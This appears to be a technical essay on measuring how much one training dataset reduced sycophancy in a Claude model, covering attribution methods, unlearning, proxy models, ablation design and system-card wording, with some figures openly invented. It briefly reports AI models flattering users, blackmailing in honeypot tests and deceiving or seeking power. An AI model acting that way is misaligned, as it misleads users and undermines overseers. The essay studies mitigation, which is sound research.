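*Concept Influence* (2026) finds that small subsets of training data can contribute disproportionately to undesirable behaviours, and that removing them changes a model's behaviour predictably. It suggests filtering groups of examples with related meanings instead of individual examples, and calls for better methods of attributing behaviour to such groups.

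The difference may depend on how concentrated a behaviour's sources are. Anthropic's relationship data is a distinct, purpose-built set, so its effect should be easier to trace than that of a tone found throughout the data. But if the set overlaps with Anthropic's other training, as it may, an attribution method could easily misjudge the size of its effect.

### Finding related data is an easier task

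An attribution method can identify relevant training data without estimating its effect correctly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test cases that only the full model got right, then checked whether the sentences with the highest estimated influence were among those removed.

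For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the top ten sentences were the right ones. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% were, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35% were, but many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as one that mentioned Paris but not France.

After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that most directly supported a set of facts and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. They used only one random seed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Evidently the model could guess most of the answers it had originally got right, or had learned them in other ways. Similarly, the share of high-influence examples that come from the relationship data does not measure how much that dataset reduced sycophancy.

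Some researchers use a model's internal activity instead of its gradients to find related data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) identifies a direction in that activity associated with sycophancy and measures how closely different training datasets align with it. Supervised fine-tuning data and preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers, scored broadly alike. For OLMo 3, the preference data scored somewhat higher (0.066 against 0.052).

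These scores describe the data, and a model trained without the higher-scoring data would not necessarily be less sycophantic. Luo and colleagues found that the examples most closely aligned with a direction for unanswerable questions were not the ones that most influenced abstention. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) also uses internal activity to trace harmful behaviours to training examples, but then obtains causal evidence by retraining on modified data and measuring how much the behaviour falls.

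### Making the finished model unlearn the data

Instead of calculating the effect of removing a dataset, a developer can try to remove it from the finished model. Isonuma and Titov's method, UnTrac, does this by training in reverse, so that the loss on the target dataset rises instead of falling:

new weights = old weights + step size × ∇loss(target data)

After many such steps, the developer tests the model again. If its loss on a set of toxic texts has risen, for example, the dataset had helped the model predict toxic text. In a second version, UnTrac-Inv, the developer makes the model unlearn the test set instead, then checks which training datasets it predicts less well. This takes one unlearning run, however many training datasets there are.

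Isonuma and Titov tested both versions on the 125-million-parameter model from their comparison of deletion and replacement. They retrained it without each of its eight pretraining datasets in turn and calculated the correlation between estimated and actual influence.

| Test texts | UnTrac, equal dataset sizes | UnTrac, different sizes | UnTrac-Inv, equal sizes | UnTrac-Inv, different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
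| Toxic language | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Gender bias | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| False answers | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The estimates contain some information, but a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in actual influence, and with only eight datasets it is not statistically significant. Isonuma and Titov averaged the results over several parts of each test set to make them more reliable, but this does not add datasets. The results also depend on the settings, which the researchers chose using the toxic language test. UnTrac's correlation on that test was 0.42, but it was −0.15 with the simplest optimiser. They caution that the methods need more checks against retraining before practical use.

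A model that has unlearned a dataset differs from one that never trained on it. Raising the loss on the dataset has no natural stopping point, so a model can end up worse at predicting the data than if it had never seen it. Suppose Opus 4.7 unlearned its frank answers about relationships. It might begin to avoid frankness and show sycophancy in 30% of test cases (an invented figure), when the counterfactual model would have shown it in 16%. The direction of the change would be right, but its size would depend on when the developer stopped the unlearning.

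Unlearning by raising the loss on the original data also leaves that data's indirect effects in place. If the relationship data changed which answers the model wrote during the rest of reinforcement learning, the model has learned from those answers too. For graded pairs, reversing the training would mean rewarding the more sycophantic answer, which is again closer to training on the opposite dataset than to leaving the dataset out.

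### Keeping the dataset's contribution in a removable part

A developer that plans ahead can store what the model learns from a dataset separately from its original weights. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, a common version, the model replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where A and B are much smaller tables. If the developer trains A and B only on the target dataset, it can remove the dataset's contribution by setting BA to zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses LoRA to fine-tune its models in a benchmark that changes one property of the training data at a time.

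This comparison is exact when the adapter is the last thing the developer trains. Switching the adapter off then restores the model as it was before training on the dataset, which is equivalent to an ablation with a very late branch point and no placebo data. As with any late branch, the result may not apply when the same data is mixed into the rest of post-training.

The comparison becomes less clear if training continues with the adapter attached, because the other weights adjust to its presence. If the adapter already makes the model frank, later training will do less to build frankness into the other weights, and switching the adapter off will leave the model more sycophantic than one that was never trained on the dataset. Reinforcement learning can produce the opposite error. The adapter leads the model to write franker answers, the other weights learn from those answers, and some of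 the dataset's effect remains after the adapter is switched off.

An *expert* is a larger removable part. Some models contain several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router that decides which experts process each token. A developer could train one expert on each dataset and later disconnect any of them. The remaining model was not trained on the disconnected expert's dataset, as long as the router and shared weights were not trained on it either. The developer has to choose this architecture before training, so the method cannot be used on a released model that was trained on all its data mixed together.

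In *model merging*, the developer instead trains a separate copy of the same checkpoint on each dataset, then averages the copies' weights. To estimate the effect of leaving out a dataset, the developer averages again without that dataset's copy. Twenty training runs are enough to form more than a million combinations.

The average only approximates the counterfactual, which is a model trained on all the remaining datasets together. Each copy has trained on only one dataset, so the average may miss interactions that arise when a model learns from several at once. Leaving out one of twenty copies also increases each remaining copy's share from 1/20 to 1/19, which is closer to replacing the dataset with more of the other data than to deleting it. A developer would need to train models on a few of the dataset combinations and check whether the averages predict their sycophancy rates.

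### Choosing which ablations to run

Attribution estimates are most useful for deciding what to test. A developer with twenty new datasets and a budget for three ablations could start with the datasets with the largest estimated effects. A poor ranking would waste some of the budget but would not produce a false claim, because the ablations would still measure the real effects. The developer would be sensible to use one of the three on a dataset chosen at random from the bottom of the list, because if that dataset turns out to matter, the ranking is missing important effects.

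To support a causal claim about the relationship data, an attribution method should already have predicted how removing other whole datasets from the same stage of training changed the graded sycophancy rate. A high score on a published benchmark isn't enough. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that researchers have largely developed attribution methods separately from ways of evaluating them, because exact counterfactuals require retraining.

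The sizes of the effects need checking as well as their order. Suppose the method predicts effects of 9, 6 and 3 points for three datasets, and ablations find 6, 4 and 2. Each prediction is 1.5 times the measured effect, so a prediction of 6 points for a fourth dataset would suggest a true effect of about 4. If the ablations had found 1, 7 and 0, the fourth prediction would be of little use. The ablations also need several runs per arm, or chance could make a bad method look good.

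If Anthropic only wanted to know the effect of its relationship data, it could avoid most of this work by running an ablation of that one dataset, which would take less work than validating an estimate. Attribution is better when there are many datasets to compare, or when the developer no longer has the checkpoint from which an ablation would branch. Influence functions and unlearning can both start from the released model's final weights, but neither gives reliable effect sizes yet.

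## Applying experimental results to the released model

A full-size ablation is expensive, so developers usually run ablations on a smaller model, for a shorter time, or at a single stage of training. Suppose Anthropic trained small Claude models with and without the relationship data and found that the data removed a quarter of the sycophantic answers. To apply that result to Opus 4.7, Anthropic would have to make three assumptions, all of which it could test:

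- The data has a similar effect in a larger model. Anthropic could repeat the ablation at several sizes and look for a trend.
- The effect survives later training. Anthropic could put both arms through the rest of post-training before testing them.
- The accompanying data is similar enough. Anthropic could repeat the ablation with a different mix of other data and check whether the effect changes.

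### Whether small models rank datasets correctly

Most research on model size concerns *proxy models*, small models that a developer trains to choose data for a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights and three random seeds. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large model on ten question-answering tests. With small models of 150 million weights, this held for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

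The success rate varied a lot between tests. Very small models were enough to predict results on ARC-Easy, but on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the only predictors that did much better than chance were partly trained copies of the large models. Small models ranked the collections well when the differences between collections were large compared with run-to-run variance. Even for models with 1 billion weights, the standard deviation between runs with different seeds reached 2 points on most tests for some collections. A single safety dataset may change behaviour by only a few points, so it could easily be one of the harder cases.

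In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models on ten data mixes and compared smaller proxies of various sizes with a reference model of 760 million weights. Proxies with 57 million weights used 175 times less compute, but their losses closely tracked the reference model's across the mixes, even on some tests where the proxies answered no better than chance. Proxies with 40 million weights agreed less closely with the reference model on two of the six test sets.

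The ranking can also depend on the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained small models on two versions of the same web text, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, reversed which version looked better. The researchers explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

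change in test loss ≈ −η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature

Here η is the learning rate. Alignment measures how much an update that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss, and the curvature term measures how much of that reduction is lost to overshooting. In an invented example, dataset A has an alignment of 3 and a curvature of 4, while dataset B has 2 and 0. A lowers the test loss more than B when η = 0.1 (0.28 against 0.20), but less when η = 1 (1 against 2).

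Developers of large models tune the training settings to their data, so Wang and colleagues compared proxies with larger models that they had tuned separately for each of 23 datasets. When they trained the proxies at standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies' results and the larger models' results was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 when they trained the proxies at much lower rates.

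### Predicting the size of an effect

A good ranking is enough to choose between datasets, but not to estimate how much each one contributed. For example, if three datasets lowered sycophancy by 8, 4 and 2 points in a small model and by 2, 1 and 0.5 points in a large one (invented figures), the small-model results would give the correct ranking but overstate every effect fourfold. The low learning rates that improved the rankings make this problem worse, because a model trained with tiny updates learns much less than usual.

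Magnusson and colleagues distinguish *decision accuracy*, the share of dataset pairs in which a method picks the better one, from *prediction error*, the gap between predicted and actual performance. They tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small model sizes to the large one. None had higher decision accuracy for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

One of their formulas suggests why effects measured in percentage points may not carry over. It converts a model's loss, L, into its accuracy on a test:

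accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula describes an S-shaped curve, so a given change in loss affects accuracy much more in the middle of the curve than near the ends. If sycophancy rates follow a similar curve, a change that lowers one model's rate from 50% to 38% would lower another's only from 12% to 8%.

These studies all compare general pretraining data in models of up to about 1 billion weights. The relationship data is much more specialised, and its effect may depend on abilities that small models lack. A small model might learn to say that it has heard only one side of a story without being able to work out what the other side could be. Anthropic would need to measure sycophancy directly in models of at least three sizes, with several seeds at each size. A similar proportional reduction in sycophancy at every size would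 support applying the result to Opus 4.7, but an effect that shrank towards zero as the models got larger would be a reason not to.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Tice and colleagues trained models on documents about well-behaved AI, and how much of the effect survived post-training varied with when the documents appeared. When they appeared throughout pretraining, 61% of the percentage-point reduction in misaligned choices remained after post-training. The share was 45% when they appeared only at the end and 28% when they appeared only in midtraining. These shares are rough because each arm had one run, but they don't support applying a standard discount to results from an early stage.

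The safety examples in Tice and colleagues' post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the documents concerned deception and power-seeking by AI systems. If post-training had also targeted deception and power-seeking, the documents might have been more redundant. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, although Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their own data persisted through a limited version of it.

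Later training can even change which experimental arm does best. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful documents to explain the dangers, added examples of refusals, and in some models marked harmful passages with a special tag. They introduced this material at the start or after 20% or 60% of training, with only safe text before that.

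With ordinary sampling, the models whose safety material started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after instruction training. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at 0% or 20% gave the best results, although the paper's overall summary still favours 20% to 60%. When the researchers used the tags to steer the model away from harmful continuations, starting at 0% worked best. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing. Still, it shows that a developer should test both arms in the form users will encounter, with the same later training and method of generating answers.

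Anthropic may also want to substitute supervised fine-tuning for reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues did this in most of their experiments to try new datasets faster, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning may predict the direction of an effect, but Anthropic would still need a few reinforcement learning runs to establish its size.

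### A study of the relationship data

The estimand here is the effect of removing the data from the final recipe:

effect = rate with the relationship data − rate with placebo data in its place

Both rates are measured in ordinary relationship conversations after all training and averaged over repeated runs. The rest of the recipe stays the same. The study could have four parts.

| Part | Extra training runs | What it contributes |
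|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two factorial on a small model | 20 | The effect's direction and approximate size, its overlap with the other changes, and the run-to-run variance |
| Matched pair at full size | 1 or 2 | A rough check on whether the small-model result applies to Opus 4.7 |
| Held-out scenario types | None | How far the effect extends beyond the situations in the data |
| New test of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | None | The total fall in sycophancy |

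Anthropic would start every run in the factorial from the same small base model. It would combine either the relationship data or placebo data with the other post-training from either Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and train each of the four combinations five times. If runs vary by 2 points, these 20 runs are enough to detect a 4-point effect or a 6-point interaction. Because all the runs share a base model, the interaction would not include the effect of changing the base model between versions.

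Testing on held-out scenarios needs no additional runs. With 40 kinds of relationship problem, each of the five runs could leave out a different eight and use extra scenarios about the other 32. Anthropic would then compare each model with the placebo models on the eight kinds left out of its training. Spillover does not bias this comparison, because the placebo models were not trained on any of the relationship data.

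For the full-size pair, Anthropic would return to the last checkpoint before the relationship data entered post-training, substitute placebo data, and finish training. Opus 4.7 could be the other arm, which would save a training run, unless Anthropic had chosen it from several candidates partly for its low sycophancy.

Finally, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and the experimental models would all respond to the same new sample of 2,000 relationship conversations. Anthropic should draw the sample at random, without selecting for earlier failures. Conversations shared through the feedback button would raise fewer privacy concerns, but the people who share them may not be typical users.

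### Combining the results

Suppose the small models trained under the new recipe are sycophantic in 20% of conversations with placebo data and 15% with the relationship data. Under the old recipe, the rates are 30% and 20%. Opus 4.6 scores 24% and Opus 4.7 scores 12%. (The small-model rates are newly invented, and the other two come from the running example.)

The data removes 10 points under the old recipe but only 5 under the new one, so it overlaps with the other changes. Under the new recipe, it removes a quarter of the sycophantic answers. If the same proportion applies to Opus 4.7, the counterfactual model would have scored

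12% / (1 − 0.25) = 16%

The estimated effect is therefore 4 points of the 12-point fall. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, the proportional reduction could plausibly be from 12% to 36%, an effect of roughly 2 to 7 points. This range does not include any error from assuming that the proportion is the same in both model sizes.

The full-size pair tests that assumption only roughly. If the placebo arm scored 17%, the difference of 5 points would have a margin of about ±6 points, assuming that large models vary as much between runs as small ones. That result would be consistent with both the predicted effect of 4 points and no effect. A placebo score of 30% would be much more informative, because it would show that the small models had badly underestimated the effect. Anthropic would need to repeat the pair about five times to measure the effect at full size with useful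 precision.

A late branch also misses any effect the data had before the branch point. Suppose Anthropic had used a batch of the relationship data earlier in training, and that batch alone had lowered the rate from 16% to 14% (also invented). Both arms would start with that benefit, so comparing them would show only the fall from 14% to 12%, and Anthropic would wrongly attribute the other 2 points to the rest of the recipe. Five more small runs, with the relationship data in the early stage and placebo data in the late one, would show how much a late branch misses.

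### Cost, and whether the answer is worth it

Repeating pretraining for a study like this would take a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 GPU, and the *DataDecide* models took about 820,000 hours in total. Post-training can take far less. Tice and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the earlier stages. Repeating the fine-tuning twenty times would therefore use about 15% as many tokens as training one base model.

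Researchers often estimate training compute as

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If Anthropic's small model had one-fiftieth as many weights as Opus 4.7, twenty small runs would take about 40% of the compute of one full-size run through the same stage. Adding one or two full-size runs would bring the total to about 1.4 or 2.4 times the compute of that stage. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to generate answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic would also need staff to build the placebo data and check the grader.

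To improve its next model, a developer has to know which data to keep, expand or replace. This is a reason to spend compute on attribution, though a developer could reasonably object that the compute should go towards the next model instead. A developer looking only at Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate, for example, might have produced much more of the honeypot data, which Kutasov and colleagues found helped little in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios.

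Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the honeypot answers with the model that scored responses in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. This worked even worse than simply keeping the answers in which Claude behaved well. They suspect that the scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in these situations. The idea was plausible, so without comparing the two datasets they could easily have adopted the worse one.

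The objection is right when no plausible result would change what the developer does. If the relationship data is cheap and has no side effects, Anthropic would probably keep it whether it lowered sycophancy by 2 points or by 7, so it would gain little from a precise estimate. The objection also holds if the next model's training will differ so much that the result would soon be out of date. An urgent fault may also justify adding every promising remedy at once and testing them separately later.

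The more valuable question for Anthropic may be whether to build similar datasets for other subjects. The sycophancy rate was even higher for spirituality than for relationships. If the relationship data reduced sycophancy both on relationships and on subjects it didn't cover, a separate spirituality dataset might be unnecessary. If it worked only on relationships, the new dataset would be worth building, and if it had no effect, Anthropic should change the method before using it again. Anthropic could answer most of this with the small-model factorial experiment, without a full-size run, if it also tested those models on spirituality.

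### Wording for a system card

A developer that decides against an ablation can still publish the improvement if it words the claim to fit the evidence. The figures in these examples come from the invented results above, except the interval in the last row, which assumes five full-size runs per arm.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Comparison of versions | "Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in 12% of test conversations, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6. We added relationship data and made other changes, and have not measured their separate effects." |
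| Estimate from other domains or from data attribution | "We estimate that the data reduced sycophancy, assuming that relationships would otherwise have improved at the same rate as other subjects." (For data attribution, the developer would state that method's assumptions instead.) |
| Repeated ablation on a small model | "In a smaller model, the data reduced sycophancy from 20% to 15%. We have not confirmed this effect in Opus 4.7." |
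| The same, plus one full-size pair | "A version of Opus 4.7 trained without the data scored 17%, compared with 12%. This agrees with our small-model results, but one pair cannot rule out chance." |
| Repeated ablation at full size | "The data reduced sycophancy by about 4 points (95% interval: 1 to 7), out of a total fall of 12 points." |

Anthropic would need at least the repeated small-model ablation, and some evidence that the result carries over to the larger models, to support the phrase "one of several causes". To support its statement that the improvement "generalized", it would need matched models tested on subjects outside the relationship data. OpenAI's safe-completion paper offers a useful example of how to describe mixed evidence, in which Yuan and colleagues call the comparison of their two released models "more realistic, but not as clean an ablation" as the controlled one.

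The developer should accompany any of these statements with the number of training runs and test conversations, and name what replaced the dataset. An interval that runs from a 2-point increase to a 6-point reduction shows no clear difference, but "we found no effect" is too strong a conclusion to draw from it. The developer should publish the interval and state that the study was inconclusive about whether the data helped.
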